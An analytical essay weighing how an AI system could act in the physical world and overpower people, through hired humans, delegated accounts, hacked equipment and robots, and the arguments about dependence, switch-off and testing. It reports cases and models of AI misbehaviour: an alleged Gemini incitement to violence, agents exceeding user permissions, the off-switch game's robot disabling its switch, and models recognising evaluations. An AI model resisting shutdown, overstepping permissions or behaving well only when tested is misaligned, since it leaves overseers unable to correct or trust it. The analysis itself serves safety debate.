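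Payment is another obstacle for an AI system that hires people to act for it. As the JURIST commentary explains, an agent has no legal identity, so any contract it makes has to belong to someone else, perhaps its developer, the account holder or the platform. Payments on RentAHuman run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. When the lawyer tried to sign up from Iran, the site replied that its tasks were not available there, without citing any law. A system acting against its operators would face similar checks, and the owner of the account it spent from might look at the balance. Cryptocurrency reduces this obstacle, and 13 of the 303 listings in February offered payment in it.

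People sometimes act without being paid. MIRI cites a group of language models that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Their operators ran them in public and had set the task, so the models were again following instructions. MIRI also mentions a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. No system had planned this, but it shows how readily people act on a plausible false statement, at least when doing so takes only an evening.

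*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit founded in 2026, describes a much more serious allegation, made in a pending lawsuit over Google's Gemini. Gemini allegedly told a user to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck, its records and any witnesses. The user waited for the truck and went home when it did not come. If the allegation is true, Gemini's instruction went against anything Google could have wanted, which makes this the closest of these cases to a system acting against its operators. It is still poor evidence of a plan, because a model can produce such an instruction just by continuing a story built up over a long conversation. But it does suggest that a chatbot can move someone towards violence without paying them.

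All these cases involve one person at a time, or a crowd doing something harmless. A plan to overpower people would need many helpers, any of whom could make it fail by refusing or reporting it. If each of *n* helpers independently does so with probability *r*, the chance that none does is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 20 helpers, that chance is about 12% if *r* is 10%, and about 82% if *r* is 1%.

Almost everything therefore depends on whether the helpers can tell that something is wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see only the description of their own task. The platform is more likely to notice because it sees all the tasks, and even crude screening would help. Seven simple rules for checking the text would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that filters must also consider combinations of steps that each look harmless,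 which is a harder problem.

### Authority that users and firms hand over

An AI system does not need strangers to trust it if it is authorized to act for a person or firm they already trust. This requires access to accounts, permission to use them and usually a budget. Banks, shops and employees then carry out the system's instructions because they treat them as coming from that person or firm. This makes the comparison with human leaders stronger, though still incomplete, because the system can rely on the user's or firm's standing without earning its own.

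Personal agents make this kind of borrowing routine. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026).

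Compared with the 72 listings from agents on RentAHuman, these figures suggest that agents will act in the physical world mainly through their users' accounts. If a personal agent orders a ladder, the shop receives it as a customer's order, and a driver delivers the ladder. Nobody involved needs to know that software placed the order, and the agent doesn't need a legal identity because the user has one.

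Usually the user wanted the ladder, so the agent is following instructions. The problem arises when the agent exceeds what the user has permitted, as one of OpenAI's models often did in testing. If the agent has access to a bank account, such overreach costs the user money. That would still be far from a plan against the user, who would probably notice it on the next bank statement.

Firms can let AI agents control more than a shopping budget. The journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American that he set up a start-up and had AI agents run it day to day. An AI avatar interviewed candidates for an internship, and an agent named Megan then tried to supervise the human who got it, which Ratliff said went "poorly". RentAHuman's founders describe experiments, including a laundromat managed by AI, in *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. They present these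 as a way to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. The company, which has three staff and a product to sell, gives no results.

In both ventures a person decided to put the agents in charge. The intern presumably followed Megan's instructions, as interns follow any manager's, because the company had given Megan the job. So a system can get authority over people without charming or threatening them. Ratliff's experience also suggests that, so far, agents use authority poorly.

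Whoever lends authority can limit it or take it back, which is the obvious weak point of this route. A user can cap spending, require approval for each purchase or disconnect the account. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI recently made a similar recommendation to organisations, advising human sign-off on payments as a defence against AI-assisted attacks.

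Such checks work only if the approver pays attention, and someone who has approved two hundred sensible purchases may not read the next one closely. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats human judgment as a scarce resource and recommends working out where it is most needed instead of simply minimizing human involvement. It calls for experiments that plant an error to see whether the supervisor catches it, and that measure how supervision changes as people get tired or oversee more agents at once.

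People who like an AI system may also resist attempts to take authority back from it. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered users less, many users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. MIRI emphasises that these users campaigned on their own, and that GPT-4o habitually flattered people but was not trying to recruit them. MIRI then asks what a smart AI could achieve if it deliberately tried.

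The episode is good evidence that people form attachments to a model and will put pressure on a company for its sake. It is less clearly evidence of power, because customers have also campaigned for soft drinks and television series that companies withdrew, and nobody saw those products as a threat. Unlike those products, a model can talk to each of its supporters every day. Even so, GPT-4o's defenders wanted a product they enjoyed, and most of them might not have helped it harm other people.

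A sceptic's best answer to this route is that every system described here has only the authority people gave it, and those people could see what they were giving. They could also revoke it by changing a password, whereas a dictator's followers have no such simple way to remove him. Safety researchers reply that people will keep granting permissions because each one saves effort. MIRI expects that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots and congratulate themselves on their boldness. This prediction about human behaviour is more plausible now than it would have been a few years ago, given the popularity of Muse.

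### Computers that run physical equipment

Computers already control much of the physical world, including valves, traffic lights and pumps. To use this equipment, an AI system needs a connection to it, authorized or unauthorized access, and enough knowledge of the particular machinery to produce the intended effect. It does not need to persuade a person to act for it.

An AI's attempt to cause physical harm through computer-controlled equipment can fail at several points. The equipment may have no connection to an outside network. Staff may notice something strange and switch to manual control. Many machines also have protection that does not depend on software, such as a relief valve that opens at a certain pressure whatever the computer commands.

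On 5 December 2026 the FBI issued a warning that bears on this route, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it to, so the title does not refer to attacks by a superintelligence.

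According to the FBI, attackers have used AI since at least October 2026 in campaigns against organisations around the world, across several critical infrastructure sectors. The AI tools automate several phases of an intrusion, from scouting a target to taking its data. The campaigns were part of a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. According to Skinner, the FBI did not identify the perpetrators or the American agencies they targeted, and announced no arrests. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations.

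As far as the FBI's description goes, people are using AI to carry out these attacks. They choose the targets, and the agents carry out the steps. The campaigns still support one part of the safety researchers' reply, which is that agents can now do much of the work of breaking into the networks of organisations that run important services, with less human labour.

The warning is weaker evidence about physical effects than the term "critical infrastructure" suggests. The FBI uses the term for government and law enforcement as well as for facilities such as power stations. The last stage the FBI names is data theft, and an intruder who has copied files from an office computer may still be unable to operate a pump. To cause physical effects by this route, AI would have to get from a company's network to its machinery, and the FBI's account does not show it doing so.

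People can also easily blame attackers for failures they did not cause. In the weeks before the warning, outages hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident.

An AI system can also get access to equipment without a break-in, because a company may connect an agent to its heating, warehouse or production line to save money. The weak points are then the same as for any other authority a firm delegates, except that a boiler acts on a bad instruction faster than an employee, who might question it first.

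### Robots

Of the four routes, only robots would make the premise "AI systems have no bodies" false. To act through a robot, an AI system needs one whose body suits the task and software good enough to control it in changing surroundings. This route can fail if the robot drops things or if its owner has secured it well against outside control.

For decades, engineers built robots for single tasks, such as welding or climbing stairs. Since late 2023, companies have invested heavily in robot foundation models, which turn instructions in ordinary language, such as "tidy the kitchen", into movements. The Physical AI Safety Institute estimates that companies had raised more than $18.7 billion for such models and for humanoid robots by mid-2026. At least two companies had promised to deliver robots to homes that year.

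Robots can do some impressive things without help. According to the Institute, self-driving cars carry passengers across cities on demand, and robots with two or four legs walk reliably over uneven ground. Mechanical hands can use scissors and prepare loose-leaf tea. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described robots that completed half-marathons and others that unpacked groceries with little prior knowledge of the setting.

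Reliability is the main weakness. In published results from controlled tests, robot foundation models usually succeed on about 80% to 90% of attempts. The Institute infers that the same models would fail at least a fifth of the time in ordinary use. Longer jobs are also more likely to fail. If a job consists of ten such tasks and any failure ends it, a robot that succeeds at 90% of tasks will finish about 35% of jobs, and one that succeeds at 80% will finish about 11%. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again would do better, but some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, don't allow a second try.

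Robots still learn much of what they do from human operators. A common way to train the models that control them is to record people steering robots remotely through a task, which the model then learns to reproduce. Collecting these recordings is slower and more expensive than gathering text from the internet. RentAHuman's founders advertise the service as a way to hire people to record household chores for robot training, so a market that supplies AI agents with human labor is also helping to reduce their need for it. Training in simulation avoids some of the expense, but Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap" between a model's behavior in simulation and in a real room.

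Being good at office work does not make a model good at moving things. Connecting a chatbot directly to a robot gives poor results, so developers train separate models for movement. Even the Physical AI Safety Institute, which was founded to warn about robots, concludes that today's leading AI systems would "certainly find it easier" to get people to act than to do the same thing with a robot. For now, the more realistic routes to physical action all depend on people or on equipment that people have already connected.

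How long AI will lack physical means of action depends partly on what limits robots. MIRI thinks that software limits them more than hardware does. If so, a much more capable AI could quickly make far better use of existing machines, and the later it arrived, the more machines there would be. Perlo and colleagues give some reason to doubt that software is the main limit. They write that companies are only slowly pairing the new models with hardware good enough to use them. Better software cannot give a gripper a sense of touch, and building better grippers in large numbers takes factories and time.

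In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put existing robots under the control of a hostile person or AI, and they plan for that possibility. They count millions of robots already in use, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. That total overstates the danger because it includes machines with very limited abilities, such as robot vacuum cleaners. They think the greatest danger would come from combining AI that can do any intellectual task a human can with robots that move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry their own computers.

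If such robots become common, AI will no longer have to rely on human helpers, which is where most of the other routes can fail. The user in the Gemini lawsuit gave up waiting and went home. The Institute argues that if the AI had controlled a robot body, its dependence on a human would not have prevented the harm. With enough robots, the calculation about twenty helpers who might refuse would no longer apply. Vermeer and colleagues recommend making robots secure from the start and designing them for particular jobs, so that anyone who takes control of one gains little. But they admit that limiting what robots can do has an economic cost, and investors have put most of the $18.7 billion into companies trying to build robots for every job.

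## Whether access to the physical world would be enough

An AI system that can hire a courier, open a valve or steer a robot is still a long way from defeating humanity. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, made this point in May 2023 in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. One reader answered that a hostile AI could take over an Amazon warehouse, ship toy drones to gullible people and talk them into assembling a swarm, or misdirect drivers through Google Maps. Lee replied in the comments that these were good examples, but he had trouble seeing how traffic jams would lead to an AI taking over the world.

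Some sceptics accept that AI can affect the physical world but doubt that this is enough to cause a catastrophe, so further examples of such effects don't answer them. They argue that AI systems need people to keep them running, and that any attempt to overpower people would involve slow physical work, however intelligent the AI was.

### The dependence argument

Lee makes the first argument, and so do Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers who wrote an essay for the magazine Noema in 2023. In outline, it runs:

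1. AI systems run on power, chips and repairs that people supply.
2. A capable agent would not destroy what it needs.
3. So AI is no threat to people while it depends on them.

The first premise is true today. Lee points out that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop, along with any AI connected to it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who worries about an AI takeover far more than Lee does, agrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Lee, she guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would have to become "self-sufficient" before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. Self-sufficient systems, in her sense, could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

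The second premise holds only for an agent that understands its situation and has a reason to keep operating. A faulty system might destroy what it needs by mistake. Richards and colleagues themselves say that a flawed AI connected to nuclear weapons could accidentally kill millions without being superintelligent.

The premise that an AI needs people also protects only the people it needs. If Cotra's guess is right and the number is, say, fifty million, that is 0.6% of the world's population. Nobody has worked out the true figure, which may be much higher because power-station engineers need farmers, doctors and bus drivers, who need other people in turn.

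Richards and colleagues compare people's importance to AI with the importance of oxygen-producing plants to people, and they expect mutual benefit to be more likely than competition. Their premises don't fully support this conclusion. People depend on plants, but they also clear forests, breed crops to suit themselves and decide what grows where. If an AI treated people the same way, humanity would survive but would permanently lose control of its future, which is also a catastrophe.

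### Control without self-sufficiency

Safety researchers reply that an AI could take control without killing the people it depends on. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule while still relying on people for essential physical tasks. Lee accepts that this is possible in theory. He imagines a society where an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and receive instructions through earpieces. That could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

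Conquerors have often ruled people whose labour they needed. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 on the day German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing around a thousand people in a country of nine million. Dutch workers then kept the country running under occupation. But Germany had an army to enforce its orders, while an AI that relies on people for its electricity would have only the force that people had given it. If enough of those people recognised what was happening and acted together, they could stop it.

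How hard it would be for an AI to get people to do its physical work depends on how many workers it needs. Cotra argues that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that it could fall so low, because the work is spread across the world. If an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. He thinks that for a long time there will be many places where people could refuse to do the work.

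### How long dependence would last

Another reply is that an AI's dependence on people only delays the harm, because an agent with a long-term goal would have reason to behave well until it no longer needed them. But agents have not yet clearly shown such lasting goals, and Grace doubts that many systems will care about the distant future.

Delay can also be very valuable. Lee expects that any takeover would take decades, leaving plenty of time to change course, and Richards and colleagues expect each major step towards full automation to give people a chance to intervene. Their case is much weaker if the delay is short. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in January 2026 she wrote that it might arrive within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

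Cotra expects that once AI can handle every stage of its own production, chip makers and AI companies will race to automate because it is faster and cheaper, and this will end AI's dependence on human workers. She doubts that regulation or habit would hold them back for more than a couple of years, since the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology.

Lee's main reason for doubt is tacit knowledge, which workers have but which isn't in textbooks. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and manuals remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems will relearn the rest by reading, experimenting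 and doing the work badly at first. Lee isn't sure that replacing the workers would be that profitable, since a chip factory might not run much faster without them.

Lee also expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Full self-sufficiency would then be a long way off, but far fewer people could keep the machines going long before none were needed. Loss of control depends on when those few people would be enough, so Lee's reasons for expecting a late date for AI that can survive human extinction don't support an equally late date for AI that can take control.

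Lee doesn't assume that AI will keep depending on people, either. He recommends keeping power plants and weapons under human control, and being cautious with self-driving cars and humanoid robots. People would have to choose to be this cautious, and some of the companies involved would lose money as a result.

### The bottleneck argument

The second argument would apply even to an AI that no longer needed people. To overpower humanity, an AI would need new weapons or a great many existing ones. Making them requires experiments, factories and skilled work, which all take time however clever the designer is, and people would notice and respond in the meantime.

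Lee's example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, but he couldn't build one alone. It took a project that employed tens of thousands of people, cost billions of dollars and, by Lee's count, lasted six years. President Truman, not Szilard, then decided how to use the bombs. *Contra EY*, an online reply to Yudkowsky, applies the point to AI research, arguing that even an AI that outthought all of humanity would still depend on "imperfect human hands" for its work in the real world until it had built something to replace them.

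Simple arithmetic shows what is at issue. Suppose that physical work takes up a fraction *f* of a project's duration, and that an AI does everything else *s* times faster. If the two kinds of work happen one after the other, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*f*. If half of a six-year project is physical work, then even instant thinking leaves three years. If a tenth of it is, about seven months remain. Sceptics think *f* is large for anything that could defeat humanity, and that it will stay large.

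Richards and colleagues argue that AI has improved quickly because it belongs to the digital world, where computing power grows exponentially and copying is almost instant. Mining, shipping and building power plants have neither advantage, which is a reason to expect slower progress in them. Lee gives a small example of how slowly useful machines spread. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he saw delivery robots already working well on a university campus, and they are still not everywhere.

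Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer that a superintelligence could make *f* much smaller. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) explains their reasoning that a superintelligence could replace many experiments with simulations and extract more from existing data. It could also build in large safety margins, so that a design would work despite some uncertainty, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories and tools. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but he doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than people.

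Simulation helps least where scientists don't yet understand the rules well enough to write them down and need experiments to find them. Grace notes that even a very clever forecaster can predict chaotic systems, such as the weather, only to a limited extent. An AI could save time by running many experiments at once, but it would then need more laboratories and staff, which would make its work harder to hide.

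### Building an army in secret

Lee also argues that an AI would struggle to build an army in secret, even with a trillion dollars and the virtual labour of a million workers. A large factory almost anywhere in the developed world would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

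This argument is convincing for an AI that starts as an outsider, but much less so for one that a government has already put in charge of its weapons or factories, because that AI would not need to build a rival army. Lee acknowledged to a reader that it was "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy is not to put it in charge. Safety researchers doubt that competing countries and companies will show that restraint.

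An AI trying to commit mass killing might not need an army either. Lee considers the possibility that it could trick someone into making a deadly virus. He assumes for the sake of argument that this would work, but replies that the AI would still need people to run its data centres. His case against this attack therefore rests on the AI's dependence on people. If automation removed that dependence, his point about factories and permits would not be enough to rule the attack out.

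The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* takes a position between the two sides. It accepts that an AI would need machines to replace human workers before it could do without people. According to the discussion, the AI would be most vulnerable to attack while building those machines.

### Whether intelligence brings enough power

Grace questions the assumption in many takeover stories that whoever is more intelligent eventually wins. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people discovered and built. On this view, we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any human to produce better weapons than a hundred thousand people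 working together. The Manhattan Project took years even with John von Neumann, perhaps its most brilliant scientist, working on it.

Greater intelligence doesn't reliably outweigh other advantages either. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which gives them little power over others. Money, allies and legal rights also matter, and people may not give them to AI systems. If a system's owners keep what it earns, its work makes them richer without giving the system more power.

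Safety researchers usually reply that people would face something closer to a new society than a lone genius. Many copies of a system could work together and pool what they learned, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing human knowledge. She treats the total amount of AI thinking as an empirical question. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

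Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humans and AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison shows how large a technological gap can be, but it also supports Grace's argument. The modern army would win because of two centuries of accumulated industry, even if its soldiers were no smarter than the cavalrymen. To gain a similar advantage, an AI would first have to build that industry or take over someone else's. Grace concludes that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

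### Evidence from the laboratory

Biology offers some evidence that the need for physical work holds AI back. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), AI's major gains have come more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because progress in biology depends on laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice could make up for inexperience. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were given a fully equipped laboratory, five tasks and safety training, but no instruction in the tasks. A randomly chosen 76 got internet access alone, and the other 77 also got leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions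 over eight weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Models that had outscored experts on written tests did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task called for specific materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

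With so few successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggested that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by about 40%, though the data were also compatible with no effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and doesn't show how much they could have helped experienced staff.

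In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins through reasoning and code. For each of the five targets tried, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designed proteins bound to it. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

Both sides can cite this result. People still had to make and test the proteins to find out which designs worked, but better designs reduce the number of tests needed. If, for example, each design had an independent 10% chance of working, a batch of 29 would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1% each, it would take about 300. In practice, successes may cluster on the easier targets, and binding to a target is only an early step towards a useful protein. Better design could therefore greatly reduce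 the number of experiments without removing the need for them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict roughly this, though they have far larger advances in mind.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, a team at RAND examined whether an AI trying to wipe out humanity could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

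They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. The team judged a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberate large-scale production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could also cause extinction, though ordinary climate change would not.

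An AI would need four things to succeed: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to conceal its actions and get people to help, and the ability to continue without human support. The last requirement restates the dependence argument as a condition that an AI might one day meet. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development but supports safety research.

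The team used a very strict standard, counting only the death of every human as extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough for the species to recover. That would not count as extinction, but it would be by far the worst catastrophe in history. An AI could cause mass death even if it could not survive without people, and it could take control without killing most of them. The findings are therefore a good answer to the claim that extinction would be easy, but they are much less relevant to other kinds of catastrophe. The team also considered only known dangers, whereas safety researchers worry partly about weapons nobody has thought of.

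### What measurement could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could collect now. Cotra wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and count how many people each stage needs. A yearly count would show whether the chain's dependence on people was shrinking as fast as she expects. She and Lee largely agree on what else to watch, including the number of humanoid robots, their cost, and how well their hands work. Lee says a rapid rise in their number, even if the robots were mediocre, would be a sign that he was wrong. Researchers could also repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more participants.

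Other disagreements concern systems that do not yet exist, so no current measurement can show how far a superintelligence could replace experiments with simulation, or whether a misaligned system would wait until it no longer needed people. Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without many robots if superintelligent systems directed laboratory research that led to tiny self-replicating machines. Lee thinks this could take decades even for very capable AI, and notes that a major 2006 scientific review concluded that nobody could reliably predict whether such machines were feasible. If Cotra is right about this route, counting robots and factory workers could give false reassurance.

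## The objection that systems can be tested and switched off

Lee would deal with a hostile AI by not putting it in charge. Many sceptics think people need even less foresight than that, because developers can test a system before releasing it and switch it off if it misbehaves. Some AI experts agree. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, gave a well-known version of this argument in 2016. Responding to the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether people wouldn't turn the computers off.

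By 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. But his old answer still appeals to many people. It claims that people would notice the danger and that they would have a working switch, and it assumes that they would be willing to use it.

### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

Swoboda and colleagues combine Schmidt's remark with similar ones from other sceptics into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. One of those sceptics is the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". The argument accepts that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with human values. It then runs:

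1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include whether people build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. Each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

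The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues mostly accept premise 1. Many people worried about AI also think human choices will decide the outcome, and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was based on the same idea. The dispute begins with premise 2, over what the checkpoints are and which of them offer a real chance to intervene.

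They place four of the five checkpoints after a superintelligence already exists, and they think premise 3 fails for all four. A system better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, sway public opinion and break into military networks, so it would not need anyone to grant it resources or weapons. It would also expect people to try to shut it down. It might have backups elsewhere, or be so involved in running power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

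Swoboda and colleagues find the remaining checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system at all, more promising. But it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it agrees not to. They doubt that either condition will hold. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. Companies that stand to profit have reason to play down the risk, and no leading AI company joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

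Their case against the four later checkpoints is strong only for a superintelligence, which by definition outwits people. It is much weaker for earlier systems, which may give people years of practice at catching and stopping misbehaviour. At least one of the four decisions can also be made now, since a government can decide today to keep AI away from its nuclear weapons.

The argument also has a weakness that applies even if AI systems never become superintelligent. It concludes that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, but they could still be likely to cause one. Most smokers, for example, have many opportunities to quit and still smoke. To be reassuring, the argument also needs a premise about how often people take such opportunities when doing so means giving up something they want.

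### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

Swoboda and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would resist shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goals once switched off, just as a robot that has been switched off can't fetch coffee. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out conditions under which a machine would have a reason not to resist.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, measured as utility, but it is not sure what the human wants. The robot moves first and has three options for an action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch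 Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty by having chance determine the action's utility. The human knows the result, while the robot knows only the probabilities.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, a human with perfect judgment allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is then

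0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is worth more to the robot than acting (2) or switching itself off (0), so it leaves the switch alone even though nobody has given it a separate rule to obey. It does this because the human knows something it doesn't.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, a good action goes ahead only 1 − *e* of the time and a bad one goes ahead *e* of the time. Waiting is then worth

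0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better by ignoring the human.

The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better than acting only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, or in other words when the human is wrong less often than the robot expects its own action to be bad. A confident robot therefore needs a very reliable human before it has any reason to wait:

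| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, human never wrong | Value of waiting, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain its action is good expects to gain nothing by waiting for a person to approve the action, even if that person's judgment is perfect, and expects to do worse if the person might be wrong. This is dangerous when the robot is mistaken, because that is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

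*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that has to infer what the human wants from what the human communicates. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, though. In the example above, a robot that is only 60% confident still ignores a human who is wrong 45% of the time.

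Sceptics can fairly use the game against the claim that every capable machine must resist being switched off. But the game leaves out the problem that worries safety researchers most, because its robot has no aim except the human's good. A misaligned system has a different aim, so a human veto gives it no useful information about how to achieve that aim, and waiting for the human's decision only adds a chance of failure. The game describes a kind of machine that would be safe to switch off, but it doesn't show how to train one or how to confirm that the training worked.

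The game also leaves out several practical matters. The human in it knows whether the action is good, whereas a real supervisor may have only the machine's own account to go on. Switching off is always worth zero in the game, but stopping a system while it is running a hospital's equipment could be much worse than that. The game also covers only one decision. Over hundreds of decisions, a machine would learn more about what people want, become more confident, and have less reason to wait.

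### Tests that a system can recognise

Developers can't see an AI system's aims from outside, so they test how it behaves. They give it realistic tasks with an opportunity to cheat, deceive or do damage, and record what it does. A good result is weaker evidence for an AI system than for a car or a bridge, because the system may be able to tell that it is being tested and may then behave differently.

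A hypothetical example shows how much less useful a safety test is when dangerous systems can recognise it. Suppose that 20% of systems would be dangerous in real use, and that safe systems always pass the test while dangerous ones pass it 10% of the time. Only about 2.4% of the systems that pass are then dangerous. If the dangerous systems always recognise the test and behave well during it, they all pass, and 20% of the systems that pass are dangerous, the same share as before the test. If they recognise it half the time, the share is about 12%.

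A system could behave better in tests without planning to deceive anyone. Training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests, much as drivers learn to slow down near speed cameras.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that current models often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI also concludes that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

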